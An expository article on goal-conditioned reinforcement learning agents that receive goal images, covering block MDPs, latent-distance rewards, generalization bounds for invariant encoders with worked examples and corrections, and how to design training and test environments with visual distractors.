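# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agents and the invariance of their representations across environments

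## Agents that are given goals, and environments that differ only in appearance

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Most such agents learn a single task. A goal-conditioned agent learns to reach many goals and takes the current goal as part of its input, often as an image of the desired result. This suits robotics, because a photograph is easier to supply than a hand-written reward for every task. But a photograph also shows the lighting, the table and the background wall, and an agent that works in one room can fail in another that differs only in these details. Much of the research on this failure concerns the encoder, the network that turns an image into a short vector of numbers (its latent, or representation). Researchers want the encoder to give the same latent whenever the underlying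 situation is the same, a property called invariance.

A user might give a robot arm a photograph of a small puck at its target position on a table. The arm has to push the puck there, with a camera image as its only view of the scene. It trains on three table surfaces, then has to do the task on a fourth without further learning. In *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) ran a version of this experiment in simulation with a seven-jointed Sawyer robot arm, changing only the table's texture between environments.

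### States, rewards and goals

At each time step the world is in some state s, which in the puck task consists of the positions of the arm's hand and the puck. The agent chooses an action a, a small movement of the hand, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). These probabilities are called the dynamics. An agent with a camera receives an observation x, an image produced by the state, rather than s itself. The agent's policy π is the rule that turns what it receives into an action.

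Each step also yields a reward r, and the agent tries to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. For the best possible policy, Q(s,a) equals the expected value of r plus γ times the largest Q(s′,a′) in the next state s′. This is the Bellman equation, and many algorithms learn by adjusting a neural network until the two sides roughly agree on stored transitions.

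A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal g as an additional input, so the policy becomes π(a|x,g), the value functions become V(s,g) and Q(s,a,g), and the reward depends on g. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a reward of −1 at every step until the goal holds and 0 once it does. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) uses a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with no further reward after arrival. Under this second convention, if the dynamics are deterministic and the shortest route to the goal takes d steps, the best achievable value is γ^d, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.98, a goal ten steps away has a value of about 0.82. A goal-conditioned value function therefore in effect measures distance in time, and its definition does not refer to the environment's appearance.

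### Learning from goals that the agent did not aim for

A reward given only at the goal represents the task accurately but provides little feedback. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a string of n bits in which each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular string. A standard algorithm could solve the task only up to 13 bits, because with longer strings it almost never reached the goal by chance and so had nothing to learn from.

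Andrychowicz and colleagues address this by relabelling past experience. Suppose the photograph shows the puck in the left corner, but the arm pushes it to the right edge. Every step counts as a failure for the left corner, but the episode would have succeeded if the goal had been the right edge, so the algorithm stores it a second time with that goal and recomputes the rewards. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them, so the recorded transition from s to s′ holds for any goal. Relabelling requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. With relabelling, the same learner handled 50 bits. On three simulated robot tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box), the underlying algorithm solved none alone, but with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. The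 results were best when the substitute goals were states reached a little later in the same episode.

Those agents received coordinates, so checking whether an episode had reached a goal took one subtraction. With images the check is the hard part.

Relabelling works with both of the usual ways of training, online and offline. An online agent acts, stores what happened, learns from it, and acts again with the improved policy. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories, without interacting with the environment. In the puck example, an online learner can collect whatever pictures it needs on each of the three tables, but an offline learner is limited to the recordings, which may never show the same puck position on two different surfaces.

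### The goal-conditioned block model

Han and colleagues formalize environments that "differ only in appearance" as a goal-conditioned block Markov decision process. This is a family of environments, indexed by e, that share the same states, actions, goals (which are themselves states), discount factor and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a). Only the images the agent receives differ. In environment e, the agent receives xᵉ(s,b), an image made from the state s and an environmental factor b, such as the texture of the table or the current frame of a video playing behind the arm. The factor b may also change over time, but by its own rule, which does not depend on the state or the action.

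One further condition carries most of the weight: every image that can occur in any of the environments must come from exactly one state. The set of all images then falls into separate blocks, one block per state, which gives the model its name. The agent's objective is to spend as much discounted time as possible at the goal, averaged over goals and environments:

J(π) = average over e and g of (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = g)

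Under these conditions, a single policy is optimal in every environment. For an agent that receives the state directly, the four tables are the same decision problem, which has some optimal policy μ(a|s,g). Because each image belongs to one state, a function s(x) can recover the state from an image of any of the tables. The policy π(a|x,g) = μ(a|s(x),g) therefore acts identically on all images of the same state and does as well on each table as the agent that receives the state. No policy that also uses the texture can do better, since the texture does not change the effects of actions or help predict future states.

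This is a fairly weak claim about existence. Many other policies are optimal on the three training tables and poor on the fourth. For example, if all three training surfaces are pale, a policy that finds the puck by looking for the dark patch will succeed in training and fail on dark wood. No amount of reward on the pale tables can distinguish this policy from the desired one. The goal of this line of research is to push training towards the shared solution.

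The assumptions also exclude more than they may seem to. A rougher table that slows the puck changes the dynamics, so it falls outside the family. A puck of the same colour as the table breaks the block condition, because pictures of different puck positions then look alike. An arm that hides the puck breaks it too, and this is not rare. In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) built a pushing task in which the arm covers the puck for much of the best route, and they had to add a memory of earlier frames to handle this. A single still image also omits velocities. Han and colleagues also assume that the state dynamics are nearly deterministic. The argument for a shared optimal policy does not need this assumption, but their training method does, because it relies on the same actions leading to the same states on different tables.

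### What a goal image adds

Visual distraction is also an old problem for agents without goal images. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), for instance, trains agents on simulated bodies while videos play behind the bodies, their colours change and the camera shifts, then tests the agents with videos not used in training. In that setting, the simulator computes the reward from the true state, so the reward stays correct even when a distractor corrupts the agent's observations.

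The agent loses this protection when its goal is given as an image. Han and colleagues do not specify the form of g in their analysis of the block model, but they note that in practice the agent may have g only as an image, xᵉ(g). Park and colleagues define the goal as an observation and set the reward to 1 when the state underlying the current image equals the state underlying the goal image. This is the desired reward, but a robot outside a simulator cannot compute it because it has only the images, not the underlying states.

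Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, proposed the substitute that later work took over. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel is a poor guide, as similar arrangements of the world can give very different pixels. So they trained an encoder to compress camera images into latents from which a second network could reconstruct the image, and used the distance between latents as the reward:

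r = −‖z(s) − z(g)‖

The same encoder provides the policy's input and supplies practice goals. Half of the relabelled goals are latents drawn at random from the learned distribution, and the other half come from later states of the same episode. No one has to measure the puck's position. However, the agent's only evidence of success passes through the encoder, and training the encoder to reconstruct the whole image favours encoding the table as well as the puck.

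How much harm that does depends on how the table enters the latent. In the simplest case, the latent has one part u that depends only on the state and a separate part c that depends only on the surface. The squared distance to the goal is then ‖u(s) − u(g)‖² + ‖c(b) − c(b′)‖², where b is the table under the camera and b′ the table in the photograph. If both show the same surface, the second term is zero and the encoder's sensitivity does no harm. If the photograph comes from another table, the second term is a fixed penalty that no action can remove. The reward is still highest when the puck is at the goal, but it changes less as the puck approaches. With a penalty distance of 3 and a puck that starts 1 unit away, pushing the puck to the goal raises the reward from −3.16 to −3, a gain of 0.16 instead of 1, and a success test that requires a small distance is never met. If b is a moving video,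 the reward also changes for reasons unrelated to the arm's actions.

Real encoders seldom keep the parts so separate. If the surface changes the numbers that encode the puck's position, the latent nearest to the goal's can belong to a puck in the wrong place, and an agent that maximises the reward learns to put the puck there. In Han and colleagues' training loop, the goal image always comes from the same table as the episode, and the tables do not change during training. This removes the fixed penalty and the flicker, but the agent can still learn to put the puck in the wrong place.

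The agent no longer learns on the fourth table, so a wrong reward can do no further damage. But its policy still takes in latents of the present scene and the goal, and the new surface can distort both. Han and colleagues used Skew-Fit, a refinement of the method of Nair and colleagues, as a baseline. It left the puck an average of 0.086 length units from its target on unseen tables, compared with 0.054 when it was trained and run in a single environment. Some of that difference may come from having to learn three tables at once, but plots of the baseline's latents showed that they encoded the irrelevant surface along with the state.

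The most direct demonstration that such a reward goes wrong involves the robot's own arm. In five simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues found that latent distance tracked the true distance of the object poorly when the whole scene was encoded, but well when everything except the object was cut from the image. When the goal image showed the arm and puck in different places, Skew-Fit moved the arm to match the image and left the puck where it was. Computing the reward from the object alone gave clearly better final results in four of the tasks and about the same in the fifth, opening a door. The background never varied in these tasks, so the results are evidence about how the reward goes wrong, not about the effect of changed surroundings. The arm is also not a pure distractor, because the policy needs its position in the current observation to push anything, even though its position in the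 goal image is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the policy the whole scene as its current observation and only the object as its goal.

The problem persists with encoders newer than those of 2020. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026), the agent plans with a world model built on a large pre-trained image encoder. The world model is learned, and predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action. The robot fills about half of each image but accounts for 72 to 79% of the squared distance to the goal, and planning by that distance solved none of six object tasks. A linear readout from the same features could locate the object to within the margin that counts as success, so the encoder had kept the object's position but the distance gave it too little weight. This is worse for a planning agent than for a trained policy, because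 the planner uses the distance when it acts, over the fourth table as much as over the first three.

The background of a goal image can also become a shortcut. *Attacca* (2026) describes agents that search for a target in a large virtual world and are trained on trajectories paired with a goal image of the target. If the goal image comes from the same world as the trajectory, it shows the same terrain, and the agent can match the terrain instead of finding the target. The *Attacca* agent was trained on goal images from a different world, where only the target's appearance was useful. It succeeded in 68 to 96% of episodes across four goal images with different backgrounds, compared with 8 to 28% for ROCKET-2, an earlier agent fine-tuned for comparison. The two agents may differ in other ways, so the choice of goal images may not explain the whole margin. In a milder case from tabletop pushing,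 *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026) reports 40% success for a goal-image policy in scenes with three objects, compared with 70% for a policy with a more abstract prompt. The suggested reason, still a hypothesis, is that people easily nudge neighbouring objects when arranging the scene for the goal photograph, and the policy then attends to those accidental shifts.

Latent distance can fail for reasons other than a lack of invariance. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) finds that closeness in latent space does not imply closeness to the goal, even in a simple two-room task whose appearance never changes. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) finds that the distance is often informative near the goal, but farther away can favour a similar-looking position on the wrong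 side of a wall. Distances computed from true coordinates can fail too. When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced their sparse reward with simple functions of the object's real distance to the target, their agent learned none of the three tasks, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. So when an agent fails over the fourth table, the cause may be a poor measure of progress that it was already using over the first three.

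## What invariance means and what the theorems guarantee

Invariance alone does not make an encoder useful, and some agents do not need it. A simplified version of the puck task shows both. The puck lies at position 1, 2 or 3 in a row, on a pale or a dark table. At each step the arm can push it one position left or right, or leave it alone. The goal is one of the three positions.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

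Φ denotes the encoder, and xᵉ(s) denotes an image of state s in environment e. Invariance means that Φ(xᵉ(s)) = Φ(xᵉ′(s)) for every state and every pair of environments. Sufficiency means that some policy given only the latent and the goal does as well as the best policy given the state itself. Han and colleagues define perfect alignment as Φ(xᵉ(s)) = Φ(xᵉ′(s′)) if and only if s = s′. Observations of the same state then share a latent, and no other state has it. Action invariance is a property of the policy rather than the encoder, and it means that π(a|xᵉ(s),g) = π(a|xᵉ′(s),g), whether or not the latents agree.

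Five possible encoders for the puck task differ in these properties as follows.

| Encoder | Latents on the pale table, puck at 1, 2, 3 | Latents on the dark table, puck at 1, 2, 3 | Invariant | Sufficient for every goal | Perfectly aligned | Same actions on both tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | yes | no | no | always |
| Position | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes | always |
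| Merged | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | yes | no | no | always |
| Position and surface | (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) | (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) | no | yes | no | if the policy does not use the second number |
| Reversed | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | no | no | no | only if the policy acts alike at 1 and 3 |

The constant encoder is the extreme case of collapse. It is perfectly invariant, so any policy built on it acts identically on both tables, but the policy also acts identically at every position. If the goal is position 2, the arm should push right from 1, push left from 3 and stop at 2. A policy that always receives 0 has to use one rule for all three. An encoder trained only to make matched observations agree can therefore score perfectly and still be useless. Han and colleagues point this out and add a second loss that pushes the latents of different observations apart.

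The merged encoder collapses only positions 1 and 2, and how much harm this does depends on the goals. If the goal is always position 3, pushing right is best from both positions, so merging them loses nothing. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent without goals inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The smallest encoder that preserves the best achievable performance has two latents, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. This encoder is sufficient for acting but far from perfectly aligned, and it is useless for prediction because the current latent carries no information about the next one.

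A goal-conditioned agent can merge far fewer states. If any of the three positions can be the goal, the two positions in any pair require different actions for at least one goal, so a sufficient encoder must distinguish all three. This is a reason to prefer perfect alignment, which gives one encoder for all goals. Methods based on bisimulation, which merges states that have the same rewards and dynamics, would need a different encoder for each goal.

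The encoder that keeps both position and surface produces different latents for the two tables, but a policy can use only the position and act identically on both. This is enough if the policy only has to act, but not if the agent also uses latent distance as its reward or for planning.

The reversed encoder is the easiest of the five to mistake for an invariant one. If the puck is equally often at each position, the latents have the same distribution on both tables, so comparing the two sets of latents would reveal no difference. But latent 1 stands for opposite ends of the row on the two tables, and the correct push for goal 2 on one table is wrong on the other. Invariance must hold for each state separately, so matching the overall distributions does not establish it.

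Perfect alignment implies invariance and sufficiency if the block condition holds. Distractors can also make this condition fail. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, which concerns agents without goals, acknowledges that moving backgrounds, moving cameras and low image resolution can obscure the agent's state. Sufficiency may then be impossible for any encoder of single images.

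### A bound for goal-conditioned agents

Suppose an agent has trained on N tables and now works on a new one, the target environment t. Han and colleagues bound how much worse its policy π does there than π_G, an optimal policy that acts invariantly in every environment. Their measure of disagreement between two policies is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of actions. If π_G always pushes left, and π pushes left with probability 0.9 and right otherwise, the distance is 0.1. Write εₑ(π₁,π₂) for the average of this distance over images and goals in environment e. The bound is then

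Jᵗ(π_G) − Jᵗ(π) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · [A + λ + δ + D]

where J is the discounted share of time that the agent spends at its goal. The four quantities in brackets are the disagreement in training (A), the limits of the policy class (λ), the differences visible between training environments (δ) and the distance to the target environment (D).

The factor in front of the bracket comes from converting disagreement over actions into lost time at the goal. Han and colleagues replace one policy with the other, one step at a time, and add up the changes. An early change affects all later steps, so the sum includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the whole factor is 198. J cannot exceed 1 when there are finitely many states, so the bound is informative only if the bracket is below about 0.005, an average disagreement of half a per cent.

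Some tasks come close to this bound, even though it seems very strict. Suppose the puck starts at its goal, π_G leaves it there, and π knocks it off the table for good with probability 0.001 at each step. Then J falls from 1 to about 0.91, a loss of 0.09, compared with the bound of 0.198. When the arm can correct a bad push, the same disagreement lowers J by far less than the bound.

The training disagreement is

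A = (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ(π, π_G)

averaged over the images that π itself meets on the training tables. No one can compute it directly without knowing π_G. Han and colleagues infer that it is close to zero from the agent's performance in training, which is nearly as good as that of an agent trained in a single environment. The inference is reasonable but not strict. If two routes to the goal are equally short, a policy could take one on pale tables and the other on dark tables. Its return would be optimal, but it would disagree with every invariant policy on at least one kind of table.

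The limits of the policy class matter because the agent can choose only among the policies that its encoder and network can express, a set written Π. Let π* be the member of Π that is closest to π_G on the training tables. Then

λ = (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ(π*, π_G) + εₜ(π*, π_G)

so λ is the disagreement that remains for the best available policy, on the training tables and on the target. A policy class whose encoder has lost the puck's position has a large λ however long the agent trains.

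δ is the largest amount by which the disagreement between two policies in Π differs from one training table to another, over all pairs of policies and all pairs of training tables. For example, Π might contain two policies that agree on every pale image but act differently on dark ones. Their disagreement changes between a pale table and a dark one, so δ is large. If the encoder removes the surface, every policy in Π acts the same on both tables, so the disagreement between any two policies can't be used to tell the tables apart.

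D similarly measures the difference between the training environments and the target. Han and colleagues form the set of all distributions of images and goals that lie within δ of every training environment, which includes all mixtures of the training environments. D is the distance from the nearest member of this set to the distribution that π_G would meet in the target. They expect D to be small when the training environments are diverse.

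The constant encoder shows how these quantities trade off. Every policy built on it depends only on the goal, so the disagreement between any two such policies is the same in all environments. Both δ and D are therefore zero, even for a target environment that the agent has never encountered. But A and λ are large, because no policy in the class is close to π_G. The bound is therefore large for a collapsed encoder, even though its training and test scores may be similar.

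### What perfect alignment removes from the bound

If the encoder is perfectly aligned over the training tables, Han and colleagues show that δ disappears, along with the part of λ that refers to training. The reason is that all training tables become the same decision problem, with one latent per state. The class Π then contains a policy that equals π_G on every training table, and no policy in it can react to the surface. What remains in the bracket is

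A + εₜ(π*, π_G) + D

Alignment makes a small A possible, but the agent still has to learn the task to achieve it. The other two quantities concern the target.

Real encoders are only approximately aligned, so the formal result uses two numbers. The misalignment η is the largest distance between the latents of matched observations. With separation ψ, two states a distance d apart must have latents at least ψd apart. Let L be the largest rate at which the policy's action probabilities change with the latent. Imperfect alignment then adds (3 + γ/(1 − γ))·ηL to the bracket.

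A small η does not by itself make the bound tight, because η depends on the scale of the latents. Dividing every latent by 100 makes η a hundred times smaller without changing what the encoder distinguishes, but the policy must then be a hundred times more sensitive to the latent. The proof therefore requires L = u/ψ, where u is the rate at which the optimal policy changes with the state. This makes ηL equal to u·η/ψ, so the bound depends on the ratio of misalignment η to separation ψ. As an encoder approaches collapse, η and ψ both shrink, and the ratio may not improve.

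The constants are again large. With γ = 0.99, the added quantity is 102·ηL, and the factor of 198 in front raises it to about 20,000·ηL. Here ηL limits how much the action probabilities can differ between matched observations. Unless ηL is below about 0.00005, this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss. The theorem shows which quantities matter and that the loss vanishes as they go to zero, but the bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a trained robot.

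The bound also treats the goal g as the same input in every environment. When the goal is a photograph, a new table can introduce error into its latent, and the bound therefore has no separate term for that error.

### From the training tables to a new one

Perfect alignment is always relative to a set of environments, so an encoder can satisfy the definition exactly on the training tables and fail completely on the next one. For example, an encoder that outputs the location of the darkest patch has η equal to zero and a positive ψ on three pale tables. If the fourth table has a knot in the wood that is darker than the puck, the encoder outputs the knot's location wherever the puck is, so it collapses completely on that table alone.

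A new surface could also produce latents that never occurred in training. The policy network still outputs an action for them, but training has not constrained that action. Both failures appear in the bound through εₜ(π*, π_G) and D, the quantities that alignment in training does not remove.

Han and colleagues do give a bound on these remaining quantities, but under a much stronger assumption. They suppose that the encoder is approximately aligned over the whole family of environments, including the target, with misalignment ηₜ. They also suppose that the trained policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability p on each training table. The complete bound becomes

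Jᵗ(π_G) − Jᵗ(π) ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + γN/((1 − γ)p)) · A + (14 − 12γ)γ/(1 − γ)² · ηₜL

This guarantees performance in an unseen environment, but only by assuming alignment in that environment, which training was meant to produce. The guarantee is also impractical, because with γ = 0.99, three training tables and a thousand equally visited states, the multiplier of A is more than 100 million. The evidence that alignment in training carries over to the target is experimental. Han and colleagues measured less misalignment in their unseen environments when they had aligned the training ones. They fairly describe perfect alignment as a heuristic.

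Recent theory has not eliminated the effect of differences between training and test environments. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) bounds error in a new environment, but for predictors, not agents. Even under an invariance condition, the bound includes the training error, a term for limited data, and the distance from the test environment to the nearest training environment.

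A different assumption does avoid that distance. Garcin and colleagues suppose that the training levels, their name for environments, are random draws from the same distribution as the test levels. If the actor (the part of the agent that chooses actions) has a latent that carries I units of information about which training level it is in, then

training return − expected return over all levels ≤ √(2D′²·I/n)

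where n is the number of training levels and D′ is the width of the range in which returns can lie. A latent with no information about the level gives a gap of at most zero. With three levels and a latent that identifies the level completely, I is ln 3 and the limit is 0.86 of the whole range. With 200 levels it falls to 0.23, even though the latent still identifies every level. So a large random sample of environments gives some protection without any invariance. Three tables chosen by an experimenter give very little, and Han and colleagues explicitly do not assume random sampling.

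An encoder can also be invariant and still carry information about the level. Garcin and colleagues prove that this information must be positive whenever the observations reveal something about the level and some latent occurs more often in one level than overall. In the assembly line, the two-latent encoder treats a faulty part identically in every level, but some levels contain more faulty parts, so the frequency of the "reject" latent depends on the level. In the goal-conditioned block model, latent frequencies do not differ between tables if starting states and goals have the same distribution on every table, because an invariant encoder then produces the same behaviour and hence the same visits to states.

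### A bound based on the shift in the latent

Other theorems start from a bound on how far a distractor moves the latent. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) study an agent that is not goal-conditioned, trains on clean images and is then tested on images with distractors such as a new background. They assume that a distractor moves the latent of any image by at most ϱ, and that actions, rewards and next states change smoothly with their inputs. Two constants limit these changes. L_π1 is the largest change in the action per unit change in the latent, and L_r2 is the largest change in the reward per unit change in the action.

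Their Theorem 2 allows for small differences in dynamics and starting states. When both are identical, as in the block model, it reduces to

|J_test − J_train| ≤ L_r2 · L_π1 · ϱ · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ)

where J is now the ordinary discounted return and an episode runs from step 0 to step T. The reasoning is short. A shift of ϱ in the latent changes the action by at most L_π1·ϱ, which changes the reward by at most L_r2·L_π1·ϱ, and the last factor adds this up over the episode with discounting.

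If L_r2 = 1, L_π1 = 2, ϱ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and T = 999, the action and the reward each change by at most 0.1 per step. The discount factors over the 1,000 steps sum to almost exactly 100, so the bound is about 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum return is about 100, and a distractor could reduce the return by at most a tenth of that. This bound looks far more useful than one with a factor of 20,000.

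However, like the stronger bound of Han and colleagues, it assumes that ϱ limits the shift under the distractors the agent will meet in the test environment. A measurement over training images does not establish this. Lyu and colleagues also give a version for an agent trained on n sampled episodes, which adds an error proportional to √(m/n) for a policy with m parameters. For a million parameters and a thousand episodes, the square root is about 32, before any constants.

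One of their remarks would be harmful if a designer took it literally. They treat the clean image as the state and assume that the latent changes by at most L_φ per unit change in the image. They then state that L_φ must be at most ϱ divided by the largest change that a distractor makes to an image. This condition is sufficient to keep the shift within ϱ, but not necessary. Suppose a new background changes the image by 100 units and moving the puck changes it by 10. With ϱ = 0.05, L_φ could be at most 0.0005, so moving the puck would shift the latent by at most 0.005, which is a tenth of the shift allowed for the background and close to collapse. A good encoder responds strongly to the puck and weakly to the background, but a single limit on all image changes applies equally to both.

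### The drift that the proof leaves out

The bound of 10 also depends on a step in the proof that lets the distractor change the agent's actions and rewards but not the states it visits. To measure the distractor's effect, Lyu and colleagues compare the reward r(sₜ, π(φ(f(sₜ)))) with r(sₜ, π(φ(sₜ))), where φ is their encoder and f adds the distractor, using the same state sₜ in both expressions. But if the distractor changes the action at step 0, the agent generally arrives in a different state at step 1, and the two runs diverge from there.

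The omission is plain when the reward depends only on the state. L_r2 is then zero, so the bound is zero for any encoder and any distractor. Goal-conditioned agents typically have this kind of reward, since they are rewarded for where the puck is, not for how the arm moves. If the bound applied to an agent in operation, it would imply that no distractor can ever stop the arm from reaching its goal.

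Lyu and colleagues supply the tool for a repair in their own Lemma 2, which limits how fast two runs can separate. Let dₜ be the distance between the states of the clean run and the distracted run at step t, with both runs starting in the same state and subject to the same random events. Let L_t1 and L_t2 be the largest changes in the next state per unit change in the current state and in the action. The latents of the two runs differ by at most ϱ because of the distractor, plus L_φ·dₜ because the states themselves now differ. Putting this into the lemma gives

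dₜ₊₁ ≤ ν·dₜ + L_t2·L_π1·ϱ, with ν = L_t1 + L_t2·L_π1·L_φ

so the distractor has the same effect as a small error in the dynamics at every step. Starting from d₀ = 0, the separation is at most

dₜ ≤ L_t2·L_π1·ϱ · (νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1)

or simply t·L_t2·L_π1·ϱ if ν = 1. The bound on the difference in return then grows by (L_r1 + L_r2·L_π1·L_φ)·Σ γᵗdₜ, where L_r1 is the largest change in reward per unit change in state.

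With the earlier numbers and L_t2 = 0.1, L_r1 = 1 and L_φ = 1, the distractor displaces the state by at most 0.01 per step. If ν = 0.9, old displacements fade, and the drift adds about 27 to the original 10. If ν = 1, they persist, and the drift adds about 297, which exceeds the maximum return of 100. If ν = 1.02, they grow slowly, and the drift adds about 2.6 million. The result depends far more on whether errors fade than on the value of ϱ, and the printed bound does not reflect this.

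The repaired bound has the opposite fault, because it assumes that every reaction of the policy increases the error. For example, suppose an arm moves the puck by a tenth of the apparent distance to the goal at each step, and the encoder's latent is the puck's position plus a constant error of 0.05. Then L_t1 = 1, L_t2 = 1, L_π1 = 0.1 and L_φ = 1, so ν = 1.1 and the bound grows exponentially. In fact, each step removes a tenth of the remaining separation, and the puck comes to rest 0.05 units from its target. A policy that keeps correcting its course can tolerate a constant shift in the latent very well, but it loses this protection when the task is irreversible, such as pushing a puck near the edge of the table.

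### Small shifts, small gaps and good performance

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the generalization gap "can only be small" if the latents of clean and distracted images are close. An upper bound cannot show that this closeness is necessary. Even if corrected, the theorem would show only that a small shift suffices for a small gap under the stated conditions. When ϱ is large, the bound is large too, but the actual gap could still be anything from zero upwards.

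Agents with a large shift and no gap are easy to construct. The encoder with position and surface moves every latent by 1 when the table changes, but a policy that uses only the position behaves the same. A constant error also cancels when the goal image comes from the same table, so the arm in the last example would bring the puck exactly to its target whether the error was 0.05 or 50.

Lyu and colleagues argue that ϱ is the only quantity in the bound that a designer can control. Elsewhere in the same work, they suggest making the policy less sensitive to its latent, which means reducing L_π1. They also report cases in which the agent with the smaller latent shift has the larger generalization gap, and they suggest the shift in the agent's actions as a better measure. The product L_π1·ϱ is more meaningful than ϱ alone because rescaling the latent cannot change it.

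Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, build their theory on actions from the start, again for agents without goals. They treat the agent's behaviour under distractors as a second policy in the original environment, which they can do because the training and test environments differ only in appearance. They bound the difference in return by the disagreement between the two policies. This avoids the frozen states in Lyu and colleagues' proof, because each policy follows its own path.

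The theorem as printed is nevertheless wrong for small disagreements. It limits the loss to a constant times α², where α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. For example, an agent might make a single choice that earns a reward of 1 at every later step if correct and nothing if wrong, with γ = 0.5. The original policy always chooses correctly and has a return of 1. The distracted policy errs with probability 0.1 and has an expected return of 0.9, so the loss is 0.1, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.04. The loss here grows in proportion to α, not α². The proof by Han and colleagues uses this proportional form to relate disagreement to lost performance, so the basic idea of Sun and colleagues still holds with a different formula.

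Action invariance is not necessary either. An agent that passes an obstacle on the left over one table and on the right over another takes different actions, but it performs equally well if both routes are equally short.

A small generalization gap is a weak guarantee because it measures only how much the agent's own performance differs between training and a new environment. An agent that scores 90 on the training tables and 70 on a new one has a gap of 20, while an agent that scores 15 on all of them has a gap of zero despite being much worse everywhere. With the constant encoder, ϱ is zero for every distractor, so even the repaired version of Lyu and colleagues' bound correctly gives a gap of zero for an agent that cannot locate the puck. Lyu and colleagues accept that good performance in training is a separate requirement. Han and colleagues' bound compares the agent with an optimal policy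 in the new environment, so it can be small only if the agent performs well there.

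## Building the training and test environments

Experimenters have to build the family of environments to which the bounds above apply, and its design determines what they can conclude from a test score. If the fourth table is also rougher than the others, or if every training goal on dark wood lay on the left, the encoder is only one of several possible causes of a poor score.

### Deciding what counts as a nuisance

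A nuisance factor is one that does not change the best action for any goal in use, so which factors are nuisances depends on the goals. If every goal is a position for the puck, the puck's colour is a nuisance. If the goal can be "the red block" and a blue block is also on the table, colour determines which block to push, and an encoder that discards it makes the task impossible. A goal photograph does not specify whether colour matters, so the experimenter has to decide before defining success. For example, a picture of a red block in the left corner could mean that the red block belongs there or that any block does.

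Training may not determine which feature of a target an agent learns to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without goal inputs to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Both colour and shape identified the target throughout training, so the agent earned the same reward whichever one it followed. When they then put the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

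*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) proposes that a single policy should be optimal in all the training, validation and test environments. Otherwise a low test score could mean either that the agent generalized badly or that no agent could have done well everywhere. A hidden change in friction breaks the principle, because the agent sees the same image but must push a puck gently on one table and hard on another. Adding the friction value to the observation restores the principle. A memory of recent states and actions can also restore it, since the agent can infer the friction from how the puck has moved.

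However, the principle is too weak for a test of invariance. If rough tables also look rough, a single policy is still optimal on all of them, but it has to use the texture to decide how hard to push. The principle holds, yet texture is no longer a nuisance, and an encoder that ignores it would do worse than one that keeps it. The dynamics must therefore be the same on every table. This is easy to check in a simulator by replaying one sequence of actions from the same start on each table and comparing the puck's coordinates.

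### Choosing the environments

Han and colleagues trained on three environments. Evidence from agents without goal inputs suggests that training on three can work much better than training on one. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple platform game whose appearance can be changed without affecting its dynamics. An agent trained on a black background lost 98.9% of its success rate on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, while one trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 18.8%.

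More variety does not always help. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (De Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to restore pictures that had been cut into tiles and shuffled. Even agents trained on up to 100 pictures almost never solved a puzzle with an unseen one. The agent needs the picture to work out where each tile belongs, so this result is little evidence about whether agents can learn to ignore a distractor such as a tabletop. But variety also made training harder, which could happen with tabletops too. Agents needed more training steps as the number of pictures grew, and in preliminary trials with 10,000 or more pictures they failed to learn the task at all.

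Distractors can be still or moving. Han and colleagues used still ones in training because their method reconstructs each image from the latent and the environment's index number, which can identify a table but not the current frame of a video. They did include unseen videos in their tests. If every episode starts the video at the same frame, the current frame shows how much time has passed, and therefore roughly how near the puck should be to its goal. Starting at a random frame removes this clue.

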